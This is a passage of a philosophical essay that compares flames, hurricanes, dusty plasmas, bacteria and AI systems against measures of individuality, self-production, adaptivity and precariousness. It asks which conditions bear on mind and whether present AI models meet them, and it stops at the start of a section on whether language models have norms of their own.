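Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, start from prediction instead of survival. For them, an individual is something that carries information about itself from the past into the future. If S is the system's present state, E the state of its surroundings and S′ the system's next state, they define three quantities:

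A* = I(S′; S)

A = I(S′; S | E)

nC = I(S′; E | S)

A*, or organismal individuality, measures how much information the system's present state carries about its next state. A, or colonial individuality, measures how much information the present state adds about the next state once the surroundings are known. nC, or environmental determination, measures how much information the surroundings add about the next state once the system's present state is known.

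These values are easy to work out for idealised cases in which the system and its surroundings each have two equally likely states, unrelated to each other at the start:

| System | What happens next | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candle in a room with harmless draughts | If lit it stays lit, if unlit it stays unlit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stone, red or grey | It keeps its colour | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Liquid over a heater that someone switches at random | It has convection cells only if the heater was on | 0 | 0 | 1 |
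| Lamp with a button that someone presses at random | It changes only if someone pressed the button | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Krakauer and colleagues class vortices that arise from temperature gradients in a fluid as cases of environmental determination. This fits the convection cells, but the candle and the stone both get the highest possible score for individuality. The measure detects that a lit candle depends on having been lit before, which also makes the flame precarious. It does not show whether the candle does anything to stay lit.

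A hurricane's score depends on what we record. If we record only whether there is a storm, the hurricane resembles the candle, because over six hours most storms survive and a calm area of warm sea rarely produces a new one. If we record which way the storm is moving, the hurricane looks more like the convection cells, because the surrounding winds mostly determine its direction. Krakauer and colleagues accept that the quantities are not enough to separate biology from the rest of physics. They look to mechanisms that monitor a system's internal state and correct it, but then we again have to decide what counts as regulation.

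### The four criteria for "lyfe"

Bartlett and Wong (2020), in *Defining Lyfe in the Universe*, offer a checklist instead of a single quantity. They coined "lyfe" (pronounced "loif") for anything that meets four criteria, whatever it is made of. Life on Earth is one example of lyfe, and they call systems that meet only some of the criteria "sublyfe". The criteria are:

- Dissipation: it uses up free energy.
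- Autocatalysis: its size or numbers can grow exponentially in ideal conditions.
- Homeostasis: it keeps important internal variables within limits.
- Learning: it records and processes information, and acts on it in ways that improve its chances of surviving or multiplying.

They classify several non-living systems:

| System | Dissipation | Autocatalysis | Homeostasis | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
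| Fire | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Damped oscillator, such as a pendulum slowed by air | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Gray-Scott spots that regulate temperature | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Smart" thermostat | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Artificial neural network | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes |

Hurricanes are not among their examples, but they would also be sublyfe. A hurricane dissipates energy, and its wind speed returns to balance after a disturbance, but it does not learn. Autocatalysis is harder to decide. Hurricanes do not multiply, and a weak storm's wind strengthens at a roughly constant rate, not exponentially, if its size and efficiency stay the same. This follows from Emanuel's energy balance, in which the heat supply is proportional to wind speed and the storm's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of wind speed.

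Bartlett and Wong do not apply the homeostasis criterion very consistently. They say fire meets it only partly, because fire cannot fully regulate itself, but that a pendulum that comes to rest and even a gas at equilibrium meet it fully. If returning to balance is enough, the toy flame qualifies as much as the pendulum does. Learning is then the only criterion that clearly excludes fire, and their definition of learning is close to using semantic information.

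Bartlett and Wong also stress that the result depends on where we draw the system's boundary. A virus by itself meets none of the criteria. Viruses together with bacteria and nutrients dissipate energy and multiply, and viruses in an evolving biosphere also learn. They think it may be best to assess life at the level of an ecosystem or planet. This avoids arguments about whether a mule, which cannot reproduce, is alive. But it makes the criteria less useful for questions about mind, because we normally ask whether a mule has a mind, not whether its ecosystem does.

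### Five diagnostics

Nicolás Hinrichs and colleagues propose five measurable conditions in *Life as Plasmas*. They regard these as necessary for life or consciousness, but not sufficient:

1. Free energy flows in at or above some minimum rate, Q.
2. The system exports entropy, so σ > 0.
3. Its own past predicts its future much better than its surroundings do. They call this quantity Φ_closure.
4. The flow of energy makes its future more predictable. They write this as R_info = h_passive − h_driven, where h is the rate at which new uncertainty arises, with the energy supply off and on. R_info must be positive.
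5. Noise changes its degree of order, but only up to a limit, and does not reduce its closure. The size of the response is χ_noise.

The formula for closure is

Φ_closure = I(X_int; X_int′) / (I(X_ext; X_int′) + ε) × (1 − e^(−I(X_int; X_ext)/ε))

X_int is the system's present state, X_int′ its next state and X_ext the state of its surroundings. The fraction compares the information from the system's own past with the information from its surroundings. If the past provides 0.9 bits, the surroundings provide 0.09 bits and the small constant ε is 0.01, the fraction is 0.9 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 9. The last factor brings Φ_closure close to zero when the system and its surroundings are nearly unrelated, so that an isolated object does not score highly for staying the same.

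Φ_closure measures prediction, as Krakauer's quantities do. Despite its name, it does not test for closure of constraints, in which the structures that direct a system's flows maintain one another. A flame might well pass the Φ_closure test, because whether a candle is burning now strongly predicts whether it will be burning a second later.

R_info is meant to exclude crystals and hard drives, which keep their information whether or not energy flows through them. Whether it is positive depends on what we measure. When a flame goes out, the positions of its gas molecules soon become unpredictable, but its temperature becomes easy to predict because the gas cools to room temperature. R_info could therefore be positive for the molecules and negative for the temperature of the same flickering flame.

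### Dusty plasmas

Hinrichs and colleagues use dusty plasmas as their main example of a non-living system that meets the physical conditions. A plasma is a gas in which many atoms have lost electrons, and a dusty plasma also contains small solid grains. The grains collect charge of the same sign, so they should repel one another. But ions streaming onto them change the charge in the surrounding gas, which makes the grains attract one another at intermediate distances, so they can form crystals and strings. Experiments on the International Space Station have produced long filaments, and earlier theoretical work by Tsytovich and colleagues described helices.

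The case for the plasmas goes through the same conditions. Energy flows in continuously, and researchers can measure entropy production by tracking individual grains. Over a time τ, the measurements obey

P(σ = A) / P(σ = −A) = e^(Aτ)

which means that the plasma is much more likely to produce entropy at a rate A than to destroy it at that rate. The strings channel the flow of ions, and the flow supplies the attraction that holds the strings together. With the power on, the grains stay near fixed positions, and with it off they drift apart at random. Noise can also move some plasmas from one ordered state to another without destroying the order.

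Dusty plasmas have a kind of memory too. They freeze and melt at different pressures, so their present state depends partly on their history. But they have no heredity, because nothing in them works like a gene that offspring copy. Hinrichs and colleagues describe an experiment that could persuade them otherwise. Researchers would put a sequence of defects into a filament, then show that the sequence reappears when the filament splits and that changing it changes how the offspring obtain energy.

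The argument for closure is about as strong for plasmas as for hurricanes. In both, a large-scale pattern directs the flow that maintains it. A hurricane's wind increases its own supply of heat, whereas a laboratory plasma also relies on an outside voltage and gas supply, which Hinrichs and colleagues acknowledge. They conclude that plasmas meet every condition, but they have no measured value of Φ_closure for a plasma, so their conclusion about closure rests on a physical description.

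### Heredity in a soup of programs

Their opposite example comes from *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024), in which short random programs shared a simulated environment and could modify themselves and one another. Nothing in the environment rewarded any particular program, but programs that copied themselves tended to appear, with or without random mutations.

Hinrichs and colleagues ran this "soup" again and measured heredity by compressing it:

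H_high = H₀ − bpb

H₀ is the number of bits per byte expected from how common each byte is, bpb is the number needed after compression, and H_high is H₀ minus bpb. If all 256 bytes are equally common, H₀ is 8. A random soup of this kind barely compresses, so H_high is about 0. If the soup consists of many copies of a few programs and H₀ is still 8, compression might reduce it to 1 bit per byte, and H_high would be 7.

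In their runs, H_high rose from about zero to a lasting plateau when self-replication began, and stayed near zero in runs where no replicators appeared. A regular pattern that does not replicate can also raise H_high, so they recommend tracing which programs descended from which.

They describe the plasma and the soup as a double dissociation, because the plasma has physical autonomy without heredity and the soup has the reverse. However, they set the soup's closure to zero because of the hardware it runs on, without measuring it. The example shows that we can detect heredity separately, but it gives no independent evidence that their closure measure works.

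### A test with the wrong sign

The main test of the diagnostics compared a simulated convection pattern from the Swift-Hohenberg equation, which represented a system driven from outside, with a simulated Gray-Scott pattern, which represented a self-maintaining system. Hinrichs and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and checked their methods on cases with known answers. At each moment, they reduced each pattern to its standard deviation across space, a single number that measures how uneven the pattern is.

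| Measure | Convection | Gray-Scott | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R_info (normalised) | +0.69 ± 0.17 | −0.69 ± 0.10 | Separates them, with the opposite sign to the prediction |
| Φ_closure (share due to own past) | 0.948 ± 0.004 | 0.988 ± 0.013 | Barely separates them, and other differences could explain it |
| χ_noise | 0.55 ± 0.04 | 1.07 ± 0.20 | Separates them, with the opposite sign to the prediction |

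The researchers therefore don't claim that their measurements separated the patterns by closure. They think the single number tracked how active each pattern was. The Gray-Scott spots oscillate, drift and divide, whereas convection rolls are fairly rigid, so the spots are harder to predict and respond more to noise. The closure measure was slightly higher for the spots, but even the convection pattern, which was supposed to lack closure, owed about 95% to its own past.

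Hinrichs and colleagues then tried measures that take more account of structure. The two patterns filled nearly the same fraction of the surface, 0.65 for convection and 0.68 for Gray-Scott. But the convection pattern had 64 separate pieces averaging 52 grid cells, while the Gray-Scott pattern had 192 averaging 14. Counting pieces separates the two patterns, but gravel also consists of many small pieces, and Hinrichs and colleagues acknowledge that graininess is not the same as closure. They suggest next testing a simulated pattern that forms a single individual.

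The negative result is useful because the predictions were on record. If the signs had come out as predicted, we could easily have mistaken a difference in activity for a difference in self-maintenance. The result would still not have applied to flames or hurricanes, which were not tested. It is also disputed whether a Gray-Scott spot produces itself.

### Choosing the boundary and the variables

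Every measure so far depends on choices someone makes before calculating anything. Kolchinsky and Wolpert list the boundary between system and surroundings, the timescale and the range of starting conditions, and say the scientist also chooses the standard of viability. Bartlett and colleagues, who include Kolchinsky, instead describe viability as a property that emerges from the system's own dynamics, such as the ability to avoid a death-like state. This would remove one choice, provided we can identify such a state without already knowing what the system is.

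Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the boundary, timescale and starting conditions that give the most semantic information. This could give hurricanes a misleadingly high score. In their example, shuffling moves all the storms to other warm seas, which makes little difference. Suppose we also include cold seas, where there are no storms to begin with, and wait a week. Shuffling would then put many storms over cold water, where they would die, so the link between storms and warm water would become valuable. The search would tend to pick conditions like these because they raise the score.

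Krakauer's measures have a different problem with boundaries. A* and A never fall as we add more of the surroundings to the system, so they can't show where to stop. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* adds a stopping rule to this approach in simulated ecosystems. A group of species counts as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does and adding another species would make the prediction worse. This gives a definite answer for a given list of species, but someone still has to choose species, rather than, say, genes, as the units.

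In *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) tries to avoid choosing a region. The method changes the contents of every possible region of a cellular automaton and traces where the effects go. A region is a good candidate for an individual if changes inside it carry through to a later region while changes just outside it do not. In a grid whose rule copies every pattern, no region stands out from others of the same shape. Building permanent walls into the rule makes the answer trivial, and walls made of ordinary cells tend to break when the experimenter changes them. Doubrovinski concludes that an interesting case would need a membrane that repairs itself. The method still assumes which parts of the system an experimenter can change independently.

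A boundary that the system itself restores would be less arbitrary than one an observer draws. Requiring such a boundary would not exclude flames and hurricanes, because both re-form their edges after small disturbances. We would also need to measure whether they use information to persist.

*E. coli* that lack the signalling protein CheY can grow but cannot follow sugar, so they would make a good control. They should score about the same as normal bacteria for self-production, but have less semantic information where food is patchy. A flame in a burner with a draught sensor should have semantic information but little self-production, and an ordinary candle flame should score low on both. A single number could not represent all four cases properly, so researchers would need at least two measures. They would also have to fix the boundaries, variables and timescales before seeing the results.

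## Why should these conditions matter for mind?

A measurement could show that a bacterium regulates itself and a hurricane does not, without showing that regulation has anything to do with mind. Conditions that exclude flames and hurricanes are easy to find. Requiring DNA would exclude both, for example, but a dead leaf contains DNA, and nobody thinks this gives it a mind.

A critic could say that theorists picked self-production and adaptivity because these conditions give the expected answer. The history of the enactivist account lends this charge some support. In 2004 Thompson equated minimal life with autopoiesis and derived cognition from it, but by 2011 held that autopoiesis was not enough, partly because some self-producing vesicles did not seem alive. If theorists add a condition whenever a case doesn't fit, no case can refute their theory. The conditions are also hard to define.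 *Genealogies of organizational closure* (2026) describes the closure behind self-production as "theoretically elusive".

Defenders of the conditions can give a separate reason for each. Self-production means that things can go well or badly for a system, and adaptivity lets the system register the difference. A flame arguably has something at stake but does not register it, while a thermostat registers the temperature but has nothing at stake. Di Paolo also introduced adaptivity to explain why a richer patch of sugar is better for a bacterium than a poorer one, not to exclude flames. If this defence works, the conditions exclude flames only as a by-product. But defenders still have to justify the steps from self-maintenance to norms, from norms to a point of view, and from a point of view to experience.

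### From self-maintenance to norms

A norm is a standard that something can meet or fail to meet. The argument for deriving norms from self-maintenance is that a cell exists only while certain processes continue, so whatever supports those processes is good for the cell and whatever stops them is bad for it.

The phrase "good for" is ambiguous. Food is good for a cell in the sense that the cell needs it to continue, just as rust needs water to spread. But the phrase can also imply that continuing is the cell's purpose, which is a further claim that nobody makes about rust.

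In *Living systems* (2015), Villalobos and Ward argue that enactivists have not earned the further claim. Enactivists point to two features of organisms. Sensing and acting form a closed loop, since a bacterium's movements change what it senses, which in turn changes how it moves. Organisms also interact selectively with their surroundings. For example, sugar affects a bacterium's swimming, while many other molecules do not.

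Villalobos and Ward answer the point about loops by contrasting an arrow, which has a beginning, an end and a direction, with a circle, which has none of these. The loop of sensing and acting includes the environment as one link among others. An observer who sees the bacterium as aiming at the sugar has picked out one part of the loop, and nothing in the loop itself singles out that part.

Villalobos and Ward answer the point about selectivity with the example of a candle. Oxygen keeps the flame burning, while nitrogen and argon take no part, yet we do not conclude that the flame values oxygen. The flame may even have the closed loop, because it changes the air that feeds it. Perhaps selectivity and the closed loop produce purpose only in combination, but then Villalobos and Ward ask why combining them would produce it.

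This demand is fair, and not impossible to meet. A battery and a loop of wire produce a current only together, and we can explain why. Adaptivity, which Villalobos and Ward leave aside, supplies some of the missing direction. Thompson notes that an organism and its surroundings affect each other, but that the organism adjusts how they interact, as a gliding bird does with the wind. When *E. coli* follows sugar, its receptors change how it swims, but the sugar does not adjust to the cell.

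A gas burner with a draught sensor also corrects for disturbances, but it does not produce itself, so the sensor serves whoever installed it. A cell's receptors, by contrast, help to maintain the cell that builds them. Adaptivity therefore shows what a system is correcting, but only self-production shows that the correction serves the system itself.

None of this proves that a cell ought to survive, but the defence may not depend on that. It is enough that a cell, unlike a flame, can make mistakes, as *E. coli* does when it swims towards a sugar it cannot use. Norms this modest justify saying that a cell succeeds or fails, but not yet that it wants anything.

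Thermodynamics alone would not provide even these norms. Swenson illustrates his principle of fastest dissipation with a warm house in winter, which loses heat slowly through its walls and quickly through an open window. In *Beyond fatalism*, Merlo and Barandiaran (2024) reply that the temperature difference does not open the window, and that builders design houses to keep heat in. Cells likewise store energy for later use. Merlo and Barandiaran conclude that organisms set their own goals and that simpler self-organised structures do not.

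Survival is also too narrow a norm. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, gives the example of the male funnel-web spider, which spends most of his life in a den, ambushing prey. To mate he has to leave the den, and he may well die. Suppose that nine out of ten males who leave die without mating and the tenth fathers 100 young. Leaving then produces ten offspring on average, and staying produces none. Evolution favours the spider that leaves, although staying is better for his own survival.

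Mossio and his colleagues have tried to account for reproduction by treating successive generations as one organisation that maintains itself. This explains the spider's behaviour, but it makes the lineage the beneficiary rather than the spider. That is the wrong beneficiary if norms are supposed to explain how things matter to an individual.

### From norms to a point of view

Thompson set out the original enactivist argument in five steps:

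1. Minimal life is autopoiesis.
2. Autopoiesis produces a self, in the form of a living body.
3. A self brings with it a world, the range of things that it can interact with.
4. Things in this world attract or repel the organism, so it makes sense of its surroundings.
5. Sense-making is cognition, in the minimal sense of perceiving and acting in ways that keep the organism going.

The argument uses "self" and "world" in narrower senses than the everyday ones. In step 2, a self is only a distinct body that maintains itself. In step 3, a world is only a selection from the surroundings, so even a lock has a world, which contains keys but not spoons. If we read the words in their everyday sense, a subject with a point of view seems to appear by step 3, but the argument has not yet shown that there is one.

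Step 4 also fails for the simplest self-producing systems. Bitbol and Luisi (2004), in *Autopoiesis with or without cognition*, compare a micro-organism with a vesicle that takes up a chemical and uses it to reproduce itself. They distinguish assimilation, the uptake and exchange of the usual nutrients, from accommodation, which corresponds to biological adaptation. They conclude that the lowest level of cognition is a condition for life but does not reduce to the lowest level of autopoiesis. Autopoiesis is therefore necessary for life but not sufficient.

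Bourgine and Stewart reached a similar result with a mathematical model, which *The embodied transcendental* describes. A chemical, A, passes through a membrane made of components called C. Inside, two molecules of A combine to make B, and the membrane speeds up this reaction. The C components gradually decay and leave holes. When a B molecule meets the edge of a hole, it turns into a new C and helps close the hole. The membrane lasts if the holes are few and small enough, and otherwise it collapses.

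The model produces itself, but B molecules reach the holes by chance, and no part of it detects damage. Bourgine and Stewart call a system cognitive only if sensory inputs trigger its actions in a specific way that keeps it viable. By this definition, a system can be autopoietic or cognitive without being both. They call a system living if it is both.

Both results help answer the charge that the conditions are ad hoc, since neither depends on flames or hurricanes. But if cognition is part of what makes something alive, "all living things have cognition" is true by definition and therefore uninformative. In *Towards an autopoietic redefinition of life*, Damiano and Luisi define life this way, as self-production that is also a process of "cognitive coupling with the environment". The interesting claim is then that a particular chemical system, such as a bacterium, meets the definition.

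Godfrey-Smith's second animal, the coral, separates norms from access to them in another way. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea all at once, in response to cues such as changes in their surroundings. Fertilisation can occur if a coral releases them at the same time as its neighbours. Because evolution has linked the cue to success, there is a norm by which the coral can do well or badly. The coral detects the cue but never detects whether it met the norm. A bacterium in a sugar gradient does somewhat better, because a wrong turn soon changes what its receptors detect.

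Thompson also narrowed the conclusion in 2011, writing that living is sense-making and that cognition is only one kind of it. A single cell makes sense of its surroundings, but it is not cognitive if cognition means being directed at objects that have more to them than the organism currently perceives, as when we see the front of a house and take it to have a back. A bacterium responds to sugar but, as far as we know, does not treat it as such an object. Self-production and adaptivity therefore support a very thin point of view, made up of what the cell can register and how that affects its survival.

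### From a point of view to experience

Nothing so far shows that it feels like anything to be a cell. Thompson's case for linking life to experience starts by replacing the question philosophers usually ask, which is how a physical process could give rise to experience. He thinks this wording makes an answer impossible because it defines the physical as excluding experience. He asks instead how a living body can also be a body that someone feels from the inside. Both halves of this question are about life, so the gap between them is no longer absolute.

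He adds that we can recognise an organism as an organism only because we are living bodies ourselves. He argues that a mind without a body, even if it knew the position of every particle, would not see that some of them formed a living thing.

The new question may well be better to work on, but it does not close the gap. We can still ask why some living bodies feel like something from the inside and others do not, as Thompson believes is true of bacteria. His claim about recognition concerns how we know about life, so even if only living beings can recognise life, it does not follow that every living being feels.

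In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. Life is then necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. The argument about flames therefore doesn't refute his view, since even a flame that counted as alive might not be conscious.

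Seth's case draws on predictive processing, the theory that the brain continually predicts its sensory input and corrects the predictions when they are wrong. Some of these predictions concern the condition of the body, such as its heartbeat and blood chemistry. In Seth's view, emotions and the basic feeling of being alive arise from predictions that help keep the body within the limits it needs to survive. He uses Friston's free energy principle to connect this regulation with how every cell maintains itself, which would mean that experience has its roots in metabolism.

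*On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* calls Seth's article probably the most developed case for this kind of view. The replies mostly attack the link between prediction and life. Godfrey-Smith welcomes biological naturalism but thinks prediction is the wrong foundation for it. An animal that acted only to avoid surprises would do best to stay in a dark room. Seth has answered that organisms must let some things change so that others can stay the same. A hungry animal must indeed leave the room, but the male funnel-web spider eats well in his den, and reproduction does not keep anything the same. Godfrey-Smith argues that prediction serves action, rather than action serving prediction. *Steam-engine naturalism* also objects to Seth's use of these theories to limit consciousness to living things.

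Kleiner suggests in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. If a flame, a hurricane or a machine can have a property that is supposed to matter for consciousness, that property gives no reason to restrict consciousness to life. Seth could reply that the properties matter only in combination, as with self-production and adaptivity. He would then have to explain what the combination adds to experience. This is harder than explaining what it adds to norms, because we can check whether a mechanism helps a cell survive but have no comparable check for whether it helps the cell feel.

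### Functionalism

Functionalists think thermodynamics is the wrong place to look for criteria of mind. They define a mental state by what it does, which includes how it interacts with sensory inputs, behaviour and other mental states. Pain, for instance, is whatever state is normally caused by injury and makes an animal withdraw, protect the injured part and avoid the danger later. Computational functionalists add that the organisation that matters is a computation, so a flow of energy matters only because it powers that computation.

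Functionalism excludes hurricanes without appealing to self-production. A storm's warm core affects its winds, but no state of the storm functions as a memory or a desire. Functionalists can accept that adaptivity matters, since detecting a danger and responding to it are functions, but they deny that it matters whether a system made its own detector. If a biologist replaced one of a bacterium's receptors with an identical one made in a laboratory, the cell would swim exactly as before for the next few minutes. A functionalist would see no reason to think that its mind, if it has one, had changed.

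A person on dialysis has lost part of their body's self-maintenance but none of their mind. However, each of their brain cells still maintains itself, and no one has yet observed a mind after replacing those cells with parts that do not. The example therefore shows that a mind can survive the loss of some self-maintenance, but not whether it could survive the loss of all of it.

Seth agrees that function may be what matters, but denies that all functions are computations. Digestion and metabolism require particular materials to undergo particular changes. A computer can simulate digestion, but it won't break down food. People who make this argument about consciousness often say that a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet. In the discussion of *contra anil seth on ai consciousness*, one participant replies that a simulated calculator really does add and multiply. Both examples are correct,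 so the question is whether consciousness is more like rain or more like arithmetic. Another participant suggests that consciousness resembles thinking, which seems computational, but admits never having seen a compelling version of that argument.

Hurricanes are also a problem for computational functionalism. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, who had helped to found functionalism, argued in 1988 that any ordinary physical system can count as running any simple program. A storm is never in exactly the same condition twice, so we can label its condition at noon "A", at one o'clock "B", at two o'clock "A" and so on. Under these labels, the storm has run a program that alternates between states A and B. If running a suitable program were enough for a mind, then by Putnam's argument storms would have minds.

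The usual answer, developed by David Chalmers, is that a system runs a program only if it would also have gone through the right states given other inputs. The labels on the storm cover only the states it went through one afternoon, not those it would have gone through if the wind had changed. This answer is convincing for complicated programs, but it is an extra condition. Functionalists added it for much the same reason that enactivists added theirs, because the original theory included too much. The condition is justified because a record of one run is not a computation, which most people would accept even if they had never thought about storms.

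### Could a hurricane feel something?

Process philosophers who follow Alfred North Whitehead deny that a hurricane is a counterexample to thermodynamic criteria of mind. Whitehead held that the world consists of events rather than inert matter, and that every basic event involves some degree of experience. This is a form of panpsychism, the view that mind is present throughout nature.

Segall (2017), in *What is Life? (Response to Joe Norman)*, applies the view to Hurricane Irma. He asks whether anything is really missing from the storm, and suggests that a child looking at it would not think so. Some hurricanes follow warm water and grow while others leave it and fall apart, and Segall compares this to natural selection. He allows that the storm can be seen either as moving by blind chance or as "a sentient cloud".

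A hurricane's path over warm water is weak evidence that it steers. If 100 storms start over warm water and drift at random, and half of them reach cold water within a week, nearly all the storms that are still strong will have stayed over warm water, although none of them steered. Segall grants that the path can be seen as chance, so his case does not rest on steering.

His better argument is that if feeling is absent from ordinary matter and appears once matter reaches some level of organisation, we need to explain how it appears. No one has a good account of this. Panpsychists avoid the problem because on their view feeling was there all along. Whitehead pointed out that physicists interpret the human body by what they know of the rest of nature. He thought we should also interpret the rest of nature by what we know of the human body, including that it feels.

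Thompson tries to narrow the gap without taking this route. He rejects the picture of matter as particles that merely pile up, because even a soap bubble or a convection roll behaves as a whole and resists being pushed out of shape, which makes the beginning of life less of a miracle. But he says that a wave or a soap bubble does not make sense of anything, because it does not adjust its relation to its surroundings in light of conditions that might arise. His account helps to explain how organisms could come from matter, but it does little to explain the origin of feeling.

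Joseph Norman, to whom Segall was replying, objects that we learn nothing about any particular thing from a property that everything has. Segall answers that feeling comes in degrees and that not everything has it as a whole. He counts a self-organising process such as a hurricane as an individual, but a rock as an aggregate, whose atoms may have some minimal agency though the rock has none. Norman then asks what makes something more than an aggregate, and Segall answers that it is organisation, which he thinks comes from "experiential intensity".

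After this exchange, the conditions that panpsychism seemed to make unnecessary matter again. A panpsychist who says that the hurricane feels, and not just the molecules in it, needs a reason to treat the storm as one thing. Individuation and closure of constraints are two obvious reasons to consider. Since a hurricane individuates itself better than a rock or a convection cell does, it is a fairly good candidate for a unified feeling if anything non-living has one. Panpsychists can readily accept this, but they can explain how the storm's feeling would differ from ours only by comparing its organisation with ours.

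### Bacteria, plants and the biosphere

Requiring self-production and adaptivity excludes hurricanes but still admits many other systems, including most bacteria. Huffermann (2025), in *Living is a Teleologically-Constituted Mode of Being*, accepts this consequence and defends the view that all living systems are cognitive in a basic sense.

Plants also qualify. When the soil dries out, a plant produces more of the hormone abscisic acid, which makes the pores in its leaves close. This saves water but slows growth, because the plant takes in carbon dioxide through the same pores. We can separate this regulator from what it regulates, as with CheY in bacteria. For example, some mutant tomato plants make too little of the hormone and wilt easily, and spraying them with it helps their pores close.

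Whether this is a problem depends on what the conditions are supposed to show. If they show only that a plant has interests and responds to them, the result is modest, and botanists could describe the same facts in other words. If they show that plants feel, many people will think there is a mistake somewhere. A theorist who used intuition to exclude flames cannot dismiss that reaction as mere intuition and should give it some weight. Thompson avoids the difficulty by denying that sense-making entails consciousness, and Seth by denying that all living things are conscious.

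*Diverse Intelligence*, another reply to Seth, instead concludes that we are unlikely to find convincing limits on what can be conscious. It cites hybrids of evolved and engineered materials, and unexpected abilities in very minimal systems. These abilities are a good reason not to trust quick judgements about simple systems. But an ability can occur without experience, so finding more abilities does not by itself make it likely that more systems have experience.

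Merlo and Barandiaran propose treating the Earth system, including its living things and human societies, as an integrated autonomous entity. They describe the rise in carbon dioxide from fossil fuels as a malfunction that moves the planet away from an optimum state. If the Earth can malfunction, it has norms, and it may seem partway to having a point of view.

James Lovelock proposed that life helps to keep the Earth habitable, and he called the whole system Gaia. In 1983, he and Andrew Watson illustrated the idea with a model called Daisyworld. It describes an imaginary planet with white daisies, which reflect sunlight and cool the planet, and black daisies, which absorb sunlight and warm it. Both grow best at 22.5 °C. As the planet's sun brightens, white daisies gradually replace black ones, so the temperature stays within a range that suits daisies for much longer than it would on a bare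 planet.

Daisyworld regulates its temperature without any part that detects danger to the planet, much like the simulated spots that balance each other's heat, so it is robust but not adaptive under the stricter definitions of adaptivity. The real Earth is more complicated, but its known natural feedbacks seem to work in much the same way. For instance, rock weathering removes carbon dioxide faster in a warmer climate, and would do so to some extent even without life.

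Human beings may be changing this. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the air continuously since 1958, and governments could act on the trend before it becomes dangerous, as Merlo and Barandiaran urge. If they did so reliably, the Earth system would have produced a part that detected a threat to the system's living conditions and acted against it. On Di Paolo's definition, the system might then count as adaptive. It would be odd to conclude that the planet had acquired a mind in addition to the minds of the people looking after it. Avoiding this conclusion requires a rule for systems whose regulators already have minds.

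## Do the same conditions exclude AI?

Whether AI meets a condition depends on what we count as the AI. If we count a whole data centre, we include people, who already have minds and do much of the regulating there, just as they might in the Earth system. Counting only the software or the chips would give different results.

### Four candidates

Most current discussion concerns language models, which engineers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A trained model consists of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. "The AI" could refer to at least four things:

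- The stored weights. A trillion weights of one byte each fit on a one-terabyte drive.
- A running instance, in which a computer applies the weights to one conversation. It produces a word or part of a word at a time, and each becomes part of the input for the next.
- An agent, which is an instance with extra software that lets it keep notes, make plans, check its results and use tools such as a web browser.
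- A data centre, including its chips, power supply, cooling and staff.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, find it hard to say which part of ChatGPT would be the agent. Text passes through the system as a table of numbers, the model is a series of operations on that table, and the hardware works in the same way whatever it is processing. In a bacterium, one network of reactions builds the cell, powers it and moves it, whereas an AI system depends on a factory to build its chips, a power station to supply its energy and weights to determine its behaviour.

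The table puts the conditions to each candidate, alongside the earlier test cases:

| Candidate | Dissipative? | Precarious? | Individuated? | Self-producing? | Adaptive? | Uses information to persist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Only on a loose definition | No | No |
| Hurricane | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only on a loose definition | No | Little or none |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
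| Stored weights | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Running instance | Yes | No | No | No | Within its task | No |
| Agent | Yes | No | Partly, by its notes | No | Within its task | Only if it has to keep itself running |
| Data centre with staff | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly: staff fit parts made elsewhere | Yes, mostly through staff | Yes, mostly through staff |

An AI model's stored weights meet the thermodynamic criteria least well. They persist on an unpowered drive without any flow of energy, so they are more like a salt crystal than a flame.

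Precariousness concerns what happens when a system's own activity stops. An operator can pause a running instance between two words, and its state will stay in memory for as long as the memory chips have power. A circuit preserves the state by rewriting the memory many times a second, whether or not the model is calculating. A power cut wipes this memory almost at once, which may make the instance seem as precarious as a flame, but the computer can usually rebuild the state by processing the saved text again.

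A simulation can stay suspended indefinitely, whereas a structure in a dusty plasma dissolves as soon as its energy supply stops. *Life as Plasmas* treats this difference as philosophically decisive. But being able to pause a system can't settle the matter alone, because freezing pauses an embryo too. The embryo differs from an AI instance mainly in that its own metabolism made its parts.

An instance is also hard to pick out as a separate physical thing. A server usually handles many conversations at once on the same chips and may spread a large model over several of them, so no piece of matter belongs to only one conversation.

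The chips in a data centre have something close to adaptivity. When one gets too hot, a controller slows it down before the heat can damage it. A hurricane has no comparable mechanism. But the chip's manufacturer built the controller, just as a gas burner's manufacturer fits its draught sensor, and the language model has no part in the process.

### How hurricanes and AI agents differ

Unlike a hurricane, present AI is not precarious, because its chips and stored weights survive a power cut, just as the transistors in Nave's electricity control centre would.

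AI comes closer than a hurricane to meeting the adaptivity condition. When someone asks a coding agent to repair a program, the agent runs the program's tests, reads the error messages, revises its plan and tries again. It detects that it is heading for failure and adjusts its actions in response, which no hurricane does. But the failure is in a task that someone else chose, and the agent will go on existing whether or not the program works.

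Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity excludes the hurricane because it has no regulator, and the agent because its regulator does not protect the agent's own existence.

Strict self-production is the condition that comes closest to excluding storms and computers for the same reason, since neither makes the molecules or chips it consists of. But a hurricane does create its own eyewall, while nothing a language model does creates the chips it runs on, so the storm comes closer to meeting a loose definition of self-production.

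A theory of mind can therefore require both precariousness, which excludes AI, and adaptivity, which excludes storms. Neither condition has to exclude both cases by itself, as long as the theory explains why a mind needs both conditions. But anyone who drops precariousness because hurricanes have it will need another reason to exclude AI agents.

### Do language models have norms of their own?

Barandiaran and Almendros require three things of an autonomous agent:

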